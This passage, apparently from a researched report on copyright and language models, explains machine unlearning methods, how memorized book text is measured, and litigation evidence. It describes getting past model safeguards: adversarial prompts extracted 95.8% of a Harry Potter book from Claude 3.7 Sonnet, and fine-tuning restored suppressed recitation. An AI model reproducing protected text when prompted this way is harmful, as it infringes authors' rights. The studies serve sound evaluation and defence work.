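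General figures on wrongful refusals are weak evidence about copyright. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 refuses harmless requests less often than almost any other recent model, but that result comes from safety tests, not requests for poems. The company has also told users that the safety filters on Claude Fable 5 trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. If a copyright filter intervened that often, its mistakes would far outnumber the accidental matches in the Bloom filter calculation. In most of them, the filter would block text that does appear in the novels but that the user is entitled to see, such as a Bible verse a character recites or a Keats poem at the start of a chapter.

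The same model can also behave differently in different products. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written various texts, including 500 peer reviews of scientific papers. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model refused 205 times for the reviews, most often because naming the wrong person could cause harm. It named somebody in 64 cases and was right in 47. The refusal rate depended more on whether the researchers used Claude Code or connected directly to the model than on how they worded the question. A test of the developer's chat app on the 500 novels would therefore show little about what customers receive through its other products, so the publisher should ask for results from each of them.

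## Changing the weights so that a model forgets

Unlearning is an attempt to remove the publisher's 500 novels from the model the developer already has. An output filter leaves the novels in the weights, and data exclusion helps only with the next model. To unlearn the novels, the developer divides the training data into a forget set, here every copy of the novels, and a retain set, which is everything else, then changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone.

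### The retrained model as the standard

The obvious way to get such a model is to train one on the retain set from scratch, so researchers judge quicker methods by how closely they match this retrained model. There isn't just one retrained model, though, because training involves chance. The training program shuffles the text, for example, and two runs on the same data produce different weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore define exact unlearning as a match between two probability distributions:

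U(A(D), F) ~ A(D without F)

A is the training procedure, D is all the training data, F is the forget set, and U is the unlearning method. The formula means that unlearning F must produce any given set of weights exactly as often as retraining without F would. Passing a list of test prompts doesn't establish this, since two models can give the same answers to every prompt on the list but different answers to other prompts.

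The standard comes from work on privacy. The GDPR has given Europeans a right to erasure since 2018, and many computer scientists took this right to cover models trained on a person's data as well as the data itself. Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still open to debate. Deleting a whole model because one person in thousands objected would be extreme, so researchers looked for ways to delete only that person's influence. They could build on earlier work by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, who worked out more than two decades ago how to remove single examples from support vector machines, a much simpler kind of classifier, and by Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015.

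An early technique called SISA gives the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation. The developer splits the training data into, for example, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held it, which is a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks quickly as deletion requests increase. Twenty deletions in random shards would affect about 64 percent of the shards, and deleting the novels would almost certainly affect all 20 because copies are scattered across the web. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, consider SISA rarely practical for language models because it needs a special training setup and far more storage. The developer also has to adopt it before training starts.

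That leaves full retraining, which takes months and costs millions of dollars even for a model the size of Apertus. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request and lets it extend that to 90. A developer could retrain once for a batch of requests, as Bogen and colleagues suggest, but it would still have to discard a finished model each time.

### Pushing down the probability of the text

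Approximate methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse and adjusts the weights to raise the loss, −log P(text), on the forget set. Because this harms the model's other abilities too, developers usually add a retain term, so that the training program minimizes

−L(forget) + L(retain)

The loss on the novels counts negatively, so the program raises it while keeping the loss on ordinary text low. A probability can always get smaller, so the program never finishes, and it pushes harder as the probability falls. For a token with probability p, the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token that the model has memorized with probability 0.99 and almost 1 for a token that it has already forgotten.

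Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model briefly comes closer to the retrained one, then loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. A developer can try to stop at the right moment, but that moment varies from case to case with no clear pattern.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts the preference method that developers use for refusal training. It treats the forget text as a rejected reply and has no preferred reply to set against it. Let r be the probability of the forget text under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. NPO minimizes

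(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

This amounts to gradient ascent with each step multiplied by a weight of

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

The table shows how the weight changes as the model forgets. The constant β controls how soon the weight falls, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

| r | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten yet) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
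| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 | practically 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 0.06 | practically 0 |

Suppose the model has memorized a fifty-token passage from one of the novels with a probability of 0.99 per token. If unlearning lowers this to 0.5 per token, r is about 10⁻¹⁵. The model almost certainly won't produce the passage now, and NPO with β = 0.1 pushes at only 6 percent of its original strength. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which damages everything else those weights encode. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

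A model never trained on the novel might give the passage a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰, but NPO's weight has already fallen to 0.002 by the time r reaches 10⁻³⁰. The same arithmetic therefore suggests that NPO could almost stop while the model still gives the passage a far higher probability than a retrained model would. How much this matters in practice depends on the rest of the training setup.

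Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They counted the result as meaningful if a statistical test could not clearly distinguish the model from one retrained without those authors. With 1 percent of the authors in the forget set, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after six steps and then quickly got worse. With 5 percent, only versions of NPO passed the test. With 10 percent, only NPO with a retain term passed while preserving most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain term, it passed even at 50 and 90 percent. The experiments needed two GPUs, compared with the 4,096 used for Apertus.

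The retain term also improved the forgetting itself, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves the model's general way of answering questions, so that NPO changes only the facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gives a fluent answer with the wrong details. A retrained model would make similar guesses. A publisher might not mind an invented plot summary, but a person who asked for erasure might strongly object to false statements about them. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoids these false statements, but the models in the study then gave the same answer to common-knowledge questions.

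TOFU is also an easier case than the novels, because the model learned about the invented authors in five passes of extra training shortly before it had to forget them. Novels from the web are usually scattered through the pretraining data. Researchers have questioned whether benchmarks like TOFU measure forgetting at all.

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried a different approach on real novels in 2023. As Lizzo and Heck describe it, they trained a copy of a model further on the Harry Potter books and compared its predictions with the original model's to find which words depended on the books. They then replaced expressions specific to the books with generic ones and trained the original model on these alternatives. They wanted the model to continue a sentence about Harry as it would one about any other boy. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives the model something sensible to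 write, but someone has to construct suitable replacements for each series of books.

### Scrambling the model's internal activity

Hazardous knowledge has no fixed wording whose probability a developer could push down. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) therefore works on activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it reads. It trains the model to minimize

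‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the new model's activations and h₀ is the original model's. The direction u is random but fixed, c sets the strength of the scrambling, and α sets how strongly other text is protected. Training moves the activations for text about viruses toward u, which has no meaning, so the later layers receive little useful information. It keeps the activations for other text close to the original ones.

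Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The model's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 83.2 to 44.1 percent, where guessing would score 25. Further training on ordinary data brought it back to 78.3 percent.

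RMU doesn't always separate wanted from unwanted abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model solved 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems. Another method, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the forget set, did better on both, with 80 and 1.3 percent.

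### Damage to related knowledge

All these methods change weights that the model also uses for other things. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting conflict between forgetting and retaining by calculating which small change to the weights would raise the loss on the forget set fastest, and which would raise it fastest on the retain set. The two directions overlapped in every case they measured. The overlap was small when the forget set was a whole category of pictures, but large when it was a random sample of pictures or some of TOFU's fictitious authors. It would probably be large for the 500 novels too, because the model uses much of the same knowledge of English and storytelling for every other novel.

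Cai and colleagues remove the overlap before taking a step. If g_f and g_r are the two directions, the step follows

q = g_f − (g_f · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

which changes the forget loss but, for a small enough step, not the retain loss. This protection slows forgetting by a factor equal to the sine of the angle between the directions. If their cosine is 0.9, for example, the model forgets only 44 percent as fast per step. The method came closer to retraining than its rivals on three sets of images, but was merely competitive on language tests. It can also protect only what the retain set contains. A developer who samples encyclopedia articles and computer code as retain data has no protection for the model's knowledge of other crime writers.

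Some loss of related knowledge is correct, because a model retrained without the removed data would lack that knowledge too. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained without biology articles was also worse at predicting articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. Where possible, the developer should therefore compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, perhaps at a smaller scale, as well as with the original.

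### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can behave almost exactly like one retrained without certain data and still retain what it was supposed to forget. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were nearly identical in both languages. When they then trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something that was no longer visible in its outputs. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to imitate the English one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English one did.

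This imitation, known as distillation, is already a common way to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues use it to turn suppression into something closer to removal. The developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an approximate method, then trains a model with fresh weights to imitate the result. The new model learns the old model's remaining behavior but not most of the suppressed knowledge, because the old model's outputs no longer contain it.

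A cheaper version starts from damaged weights instead of random ones:

W_start = (1 − a) × W_unlearned + a × s × N

N is random noise, s is its scale, and a sets the amount of damage, from none at 0 to complete at 1. More damage makes the forgotten material harder to relearn, but the model needs more training to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

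At the prices estimated for Apertus, that would still be about $7 million to $14 million, assuming the ratio holds for a model 700 times larger than the ones tested. The developer may save more on searching the data, because Lee and colleagues labeled only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas retraining requires finding every copy of the novels. A publisher that objects to any use of its novels might still complain, because unlabeled copies could remain in the text used to train the new model by imitation.

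The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge. The model became more resistant to relearning that knowledge, but its score on MMLU, the academic test, fell by 4.88 percent, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. They attribute the weaker results to distilling on only 0.015 percent as much text as the model was originally trained on.

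### Putting chosen knowledge in separate weights

If the knowledge were all in one part of the network, the developer could delete that part. Gradient routing tries to arrange this during training by controlling which weights learn from which text. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra units to the network, let text from the forget set update mainly those units, and delete them when training ends. A little more training on other text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

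They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labeled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than retraining without the labeled ones did. The likely reason, which they call absorption, is that once the extra units have become good at predicting the labeled stories, they also help to predict the unlabeled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those. The model also got worse at the other stories, and more so when the researchers applied routing to more of the data.

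Absorption could help with the novels, since a search of the training data will miss some copies. Shilov and colleagues measured it with an improved version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is 0.7 percent of the unlabeled tokens, a figure they call the leak. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights. Spanish is also much easier to tell from English than one detective novel is from another. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ghosal and colleagues that used a similar approach on memorized passages.

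In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. At the same performance on general subjects, deleting these weights removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles. Relearning the lost biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 million to 92 million after filtering. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. That extra computation is much less than retraining would need, but the developer has to decide what to isolate before training starts, which is possible for virology but not for the work of a publisher that complains two years later.

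Jin and colleagues extend the approach to finished models with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The developer finds the experts that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does, copies them, and weakens the originals. The developer then trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while ordinary text is processed without the copies and updates only the original experts. The router learns to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text to the originals. After training, the developer removes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

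When the copied experts were removed, Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP biology questions fell by 48.4 percentage points, while its MMLU score changed by less than 3. After further training on 250 million tokens, its biology score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. But in this procedure, the developer reattaches the copied experts for later training and removes them again before release. An outsider who retrains the released model won't have those experts to absorb what it learns, so the result is better evidence about the developer's own later training than about misuse. The procedure also needs a final round of RMU, which shows that some hazardous knowledge stays in the other weights.

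A developer could keep the full model for approved researchers and release the reduced one to everyone else. In 2026, Roland and colleagues designed another modular method, GRAM, for this kind of access control.

### Modules trained on one owner's data

Separate weights could also let the publisher license its novels and later withdraw them. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a model called FlexOlmo for this purpose. Each data owner receives a copy of a model trained on public text and trains an extra expert on its own data, without showing the data to anyone. The developer then combines the experts into one mixture-of-experts model without joint training. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes that owner's expert, and nothing learned from the owner's private copy of the data remains in the model.

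The largest version had 37 billion weights. Across 31 tests, adding the owners' experts improved on the public model by an average of 41 percent. The researchers used stand-ins for private datasets, so this shows that the design works but not that publishers would take part. Giving a separate expert to everyone who might object would also be impractical, since each expert adds billions of weights.

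The guarantee covers only data that went into the expert. Cloud and colleagues tested an older modular design, DEMix, on the forest stories and found that it failed unless every forest story carried a label. The rest of the model had learned from the unlabeled stories, so removing the forest module did not make the model any worse at predicting them. If the public text contains pirated copies of the 500 novels, the model may still recite them after the publisher withdraws its expert.

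### What unlearning can promise

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning can do what courts and officials may expect of it, and much of their argument would hold even if every unlearning method worked perfectly. A retrained model lacks only the documents that someone chose to remove, and there may be no right way to choose them. To stop an image generator from drawing Spider-Man, a developer could delete all the official pictures but leave photographs of children in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue would ruin the generator. Similarly, a privacy request to delete someone's pictures might or might not cover family photographs, or a street scene with that person in the background.

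A model can also infer things that were never in its training data. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's medical records. The model may have learned from the records of similar people, and if a user supplies the person's age and address, it may correctly guess their illness. Users can also paste the forgotten material into a prompt.

Whether this matters depends on the demand. Someone who objects only to the use of their data without consent may have no complaint if the model infers the same facts from the data of people who did consent. Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases the parties' real concern is suppression. They expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts and to accept imperfect results.

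They also reject an argument that developers might make in court. A developer accused of copying a novel could train a second model without it, show that the second model writes a similar passage, and conclude that the novel was not the cause. But the second model may have trained on other copies of the novel or on works derived from it. Different passages would also prove little, because chance alone can make two models differ.

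Drawing up a complete list is a less serious problem for hazardous subjects than Bogen and colleagues suggest, though it remains one for a publisher that wants every copy of its novels gone. Lee and colleagues distinguish unlearning for privacy, where the forget set is a list of records, from unlearning for safety, where it is a sample of an unwanted ability. A sample doesn't have to be complete. For example, Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, in a model with 700 million weights. The model also got worse at predicting other words in virology texts, by much more than it did on general text.

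Bogen and colleagues also think the technical methods are unlikely to improve much soon. Selective gradient masking and REX count against that prediction, at least in the settings tested so far. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviewed mainly gradient-based methods up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the families it examined matched a retrained model. The objection about prompts also still applies. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to fail when a user supplies the missing information, and present it as one layer of defense among several.

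Shankar and colleagues think suppression is enough for copyrighted text but not for hazardous knowledge, where they consider true forgetting the minimum useful defense. Their view on copyrighted text is reasonable if the only concern is users extracting it with prompts, but suppression wouldn't satisfy a court that treats the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did.

### Repeated requests and legal demands

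A large developer would receive many demands. After making its model unlearn the 500 novels, it might have to do the same for a newspaper's archive and then for the personal details of several thousand people. Each round starts from weights that the previous one altered, so small losses can add up. The retain set for one round may also contain quotations from material the model unlearned earlier, and training on those could bring some of it back. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books, using models with 7 billion weights. They found that existing methods increasingly damaged the model's general abilities as requests accumulated. Shankar and colleagues still listed repeated requests as an open problem in 2026.

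The developer can reduce the damage by keeping the original weights and, each time a new demand arrives, using them to unlearn the material from all the demands together. But it then has to keep a model that still contains everything it was told to remove, and the forget set grows with each demand. If the demands keep coming, it makes more sense to rely on a filter until the next full training run and leave the disputed material out of that run.

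In the disputes described earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI publicly relied on filters, refusal training, blocked prompts and the deletion of pirated files, not on unlearning. That doesn't rule out private use, especially by Anthropic, whose public declaration has most of its technical details blacked out. The Harry Potter work at Microsoft was a research demonstration, not a response to a legal demand.

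A developer's lawyers would have reason to be cautious about unlearning even if the engineers were confident in it. The developer can switch on a filter within days and adjust it when it fails. But if it claims that the novels are gone from the weights, the publisher's experts can look for them, and they would disprove the claim by recovering a single chapter.

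## Measuring how much protected text a model can still produce

After the developer adds a filter, trains refusals or tries unlearning, someone has to test whether the model can still recite the 500 novels. The developer's testers might send a few hundred prompts and find nothing, while the publisher's experts recover a whole chapter, and both could be reporting honestly. Their results depend on how long a match must be to count, how often they repeat each prompt, and whether they test the product, a modified model or the bare weights.

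### Which matches count

A tester compares the model's output with a novel and looks for runs of identical words. Short runs prove little, because every English writer produces them. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, which Cooper describes as the field's standard for evidence of memorization.

A rough calculation shows why the length of a match matters. If two unrelated pieces of English agree on each successive token one time in ten, a run of five words (about seven tokens) matches a given place in a novel by accident once in 10 million comparisons. A tester who generates 10 million words and compares them with every position in a 100,000-word novel makes a trillion comparisons, and should expect about 100,000 accidental matches. For runs of 50 tokens, the expected number is 10⁻³⁸.

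Researchers use the threshold as a standard of proof, but it is not a legal limit. A song's chorus may be shorter than 37 words, and a court could still object to a model that reproduces it.

Exact matching can miss a long recitation because of a few wrong words, as it can in an output filter. Researchers therefore also count near-verbatim text. They typically join matching runs of words separated by only a few differences, and count the result if it is long enough. The runs must be fairly long to begin with, or short coincidental matches could be joined into a long passage.

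A negative control measures how often a procedure gives false alarms. The tester runs the same measurement on text that cannot have been in the model's training data, such as books published after training ended. A publisher can use its unpublished novels. If the procedure finds 12 percent of an unpublished novel in the model's output, a score of 15 percent for a published one is weak evidence that the model memorized it.

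### How often to try

Chat models usually choose among the likely next tokens at random, so the same prompt can give different text each time. If P is the probability of a whole passage, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

and the number of tries that gives a chance c of seeing it is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − P)

The table applies this to a passage of fifty tokens.

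| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the passage | Chance of seeing it in 100 tries | Tries for an even chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | practically 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 99.97% | 9 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 40% | about 134 | about 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | 0.14% | about 48,600 | about 210,000 |

Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages from the novels, giving each correct next token a probability of 0.9. A tester who tries each passage once will see the model reproduce about five of them. If the tester tries each passage 580 times, the same model will reproduce about 950 at least once.

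Some testers make the model always choose its most likely token, so that every run gives the same output. This method misses any passage in which even one correct token is only the second most likely, though the model may still produce that passage regularly under its normal settings.

Anyone with a model's weights can use probabilistic extraction to calculate the probability that the model will produce a passage, without sampling any output. They feed the passage into the model, read off the probability it gave to each correct token, and multiply these probabilities. One pass gives a more exact answer than sampling 48,600 times.

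The 500 novels contain about 1.36 million consecutive passages of fifty tokens. Trying each one 134 times would generate about 9 billion tokens. That would cost about $137,000 at $15 per million tokens, the list price Cooper gives for output from a GPT-4o model that a customer has trained further. For a closed model, an outsider therefore has to rely on a sample of passages. The developer has the weights and can calculate the probabilities for every passage, so the publisher should ask for those probabilities rather than a list of prompts that failed to produce the protected text.

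### Whole books from open-weight and commercial models

Cooper and colleagues applied probabilistic extraction to books in their 2025 study of open-weight models. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. One version of the study covers 50 books and 17 models, and another covers 200 books.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to continue a passage correctly at least half the time, which requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. An older Llama model of similar size had memorized only 4.4 percent of the same book. By the same measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta. Because the results vary so much between books, nobody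 can tell from testing a few best sellers how much of the other 490 or so novels the model has memorized.

The study also found that, when given the opening words of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B generated the entire book, more than 300 pages, nearly word for word.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar test on four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They could not read the probabilities, and they had to deal with refusals and filters. They counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words, which makes false alarms very unlikely. As a negative control, they tried to extract a novel published after the models' training and got nothing. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book.

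| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did they need adversarial prompts? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, with many more attempts | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its 4 percent reflects its safeguards at least as much as its memory. Extracting a novel for $120 makes little sense when a shop sells it for $15, but $2.44 for three-quarters of it is cheaper than a paperback. All four models are now old, so these figures may not describe current products.

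### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

OpenAI, Google and other companies let customers fine-tune commercial models, which means training them further on the customers' own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues tested whether safeguards against reciting books still work after fine-tuning. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned each model on other books, then prompted it with summaries of passages from the test books and collected 100 outputs for each passage.

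Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never produced more than 26 consecutive words from any of the books. Afterwards, the longest passages in a single output exceeded 460 words. The paper's most prominent claim was that the models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some books. This figure is the share of a book's words that fall in at least one matching run of five or more words, across all outputs combined.

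The choice of fine-tuning books made little difference. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well. Machine-written stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores the models' access to text they had stored during pretraining.

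The researchers ran their most informative experiment on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta publishes the model's weights from both before and after chat training. This let them measure the same books at each stage.

| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage in runs of five or more words |
|---|---|
| Before chat training | up to 92.0% |
| After chat training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

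Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning used only English text.

#### Cooper's critique

In September 2026, Cooper published a critique of the paper, explaining that current and prospective plaintiffs had been asking whether they could cite it in court. Cooper had seen a draft in March, before the paper's release, and raised some of the same problems then. Cooper also co-wrote both of the book studies described above, which use stricter measures.

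The main criticism is of the five-word minimum. For each book, the procedure generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, then counts every five-word run that matches anywhere in the book. If a phrase appears once in the outputs and six times in the book, all six places count as covered. Cooper found that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20 and 51 percent, even though no matching run in the passage the prompt had asked for was longer than 20 words.

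For Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends*, for example, Gemini's coverage was 40.5 percent, but its longest match was 19 words. Gemini may still have memorized some of the novel, because a search confined to the requested passage can miss text from elsewhere in the book. Models often produce the wrong passage. Of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, 39.9 percent came from a different part of the book than the prompt described. A tester should therefore compare each output with the whole book, but require much longer matches.

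Cooper's second objection is that a detailed summary, used as a prompt, gives the model the names, the events and some of the original words. In Cooper's invented example, the prompt mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decide one night to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and those eight words happen to match the book. Liu and colleagues discard matches that repeat five consecutive words of the prompt, but this match doesn't, so it counts as memorized text.

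Cooper wanted a negative control that ran the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Such a control could have measured both problems, but the paper didn't include one. The closest it came was fine-tuning on machine-written stories, which Liu and colleagues had described as giving "near-zero extraction". But GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4 percent in that experiment, compared with 6.3 percent before any fine-tuning. Cooper points out that 19.4 percent can't count as near zero in one experiment and as a fifth of a book in another.

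The last objection is about cost, which the paper didn't report. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 a book. Someone who paid this would get scattered fragments mixed with invented text, and would need the book to write the prompts and pick out the genuine fragments. Cooper concludes that this is no substitute for buying the book.

#### What the revised paper shows

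The current version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes a breakdown of the matches by length, which Cooper had found missing. The breakdown assigns every covered word to the longest matching run that contains it.

| Length of matching run | Fine-tuned on a different author (153 results) | Fine-tuned on the same author (90 results) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
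| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Average coverage of the book | 48.5% | 35.2% |

In the tests across authors, average coverage was 48.5 percent, but only 5.6 percent of that, or about 2.7 percent of the text, was in runs of 50 words or more. Runs of at least 20 words made up about 5.7 percent of the text. The field's usual threshold of 37 words lies between these lengths, so by that standard the models reproduced about 3 to 6 percent of an average book. When the fine-tuning used other books by the same author, the range was about 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

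The models reproduced a few books far more than average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more, and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini reproduced 41.6 percent of *Sapiens*. Coincidence can't explain any of these. Coverage was also strongly related to how many Goodreads ratings a book had, which fits the earlier evidence that widely copied books are memorized best.

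The other addition is two controls that estimate how much coverage arises by chance. Comparing a book with an unrelated book gave an average of 0.9 percent, while comparing it with a fine-tuned model's outputs about an unrelated book gave 11.1 percent. The second figure is more relevant, and it suggests that nearly a third of the 35.2 percent average in the same-author tests could be coincidence.

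These controls don't settle whether leakage occurred, though. The outputs in the second control came from prompts about a different book, so names and events from the right book could not have leaked into them. Liu and colleagues address leakage separately by checking whether summaries that resembled the original more closely led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, they found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that leakage did not produce the long matches, though Cooper never suggested that it did. The evidence is weaker for short matches, because the test considered only the longest match for each passage. Measuring how much of the five-word coverage comes from the prompts would require books that the models had never seen.

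The revised paper still leads with the figure of 85–90 percent and still includes the question of why anyone would respect a paywall when a model can supply the text. The critique weakens both, because the large figure is mostly a count of short phrases and the procedure needs a copy of the book to begin with. The revision cites cost as the reason for testing only GPT-4o before fine-tuning, but gives no amount there.

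Coverage of each book was closely correlated across the three models, which also tended to reproduce the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data, which is plausible. But all three models also received summaries of the same passages, so any original wording that leaked into the summaries would produce some of the same agreement.

The evidence still supports the finding that fine-tuning can bring back long passages. Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text in commercial models. The Llama experiment also holds up well, even though it relies on the five-word measure. After chat training, the model scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, which is close to chance. If leaked words and common phrases alone could produce a score of 92 percent, they should have produced a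 high score then too. The model must have stored the books before chat training, which then mostly suppressed them. The longest covered stretch was 2,680 words, but it probably combines several outputs, because the test passages were only 300 to 500 words.

A developer that sells fine-tuning should also test fine-tuned versions of its model, because results from the ordinary chatbot don't carry over to them. Filters may still help with these versions, since Google's filter lowered Gemini's scores in the experiments by blocking some of its outputs.

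### What ordinary users receive

These studies measure what a determined person can get out of a model. OpenAI has measured what its users actually get, and reports far less. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4 in the news publishers' case, reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million.

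According to the brief, the publishers' own experts found rates ranging from 0.02 per million for The Intercept's articles to 1.1 per million for those of The New York Times and the Daily News group. The longest copies mentioned in the brief were 29 and 43 words.

OpenAI (2026) reported similar results on the same day in the case brought by authors, which concerns 212 books. Its expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations. Twelve were 32 words or shorter, below the researchers' usual threshold, and the longest was 122 words. The authors' side searched 108 million conversation logs and found 31 copies.

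Chance has little effect on the count of 24. Another sample of 20 million conversations, drawn the same way, would probably give a count between about 15 and 36, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million. It is harder to tell whether the sample represents all of ChatGPT's conversations.

Two months before the brief, the publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), had moved for sanctions and asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued, including ones that users had deleted themselves, and replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample with others. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web. They had originally asked for 120 million conversations.

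The substitutions alone probably can't change the conclusion much. Even if the missing tenth had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the overall rate would be only about 2.3 per million. The deleted conversations are a bigger unknown, since people who use a chatbot to read a paywalled article may be more likely than others to delete the chat. The complaint about web retrieval matters to the lawsuit but not to a test of memorization, because retrieved text comes from the web page, not the model's weights.

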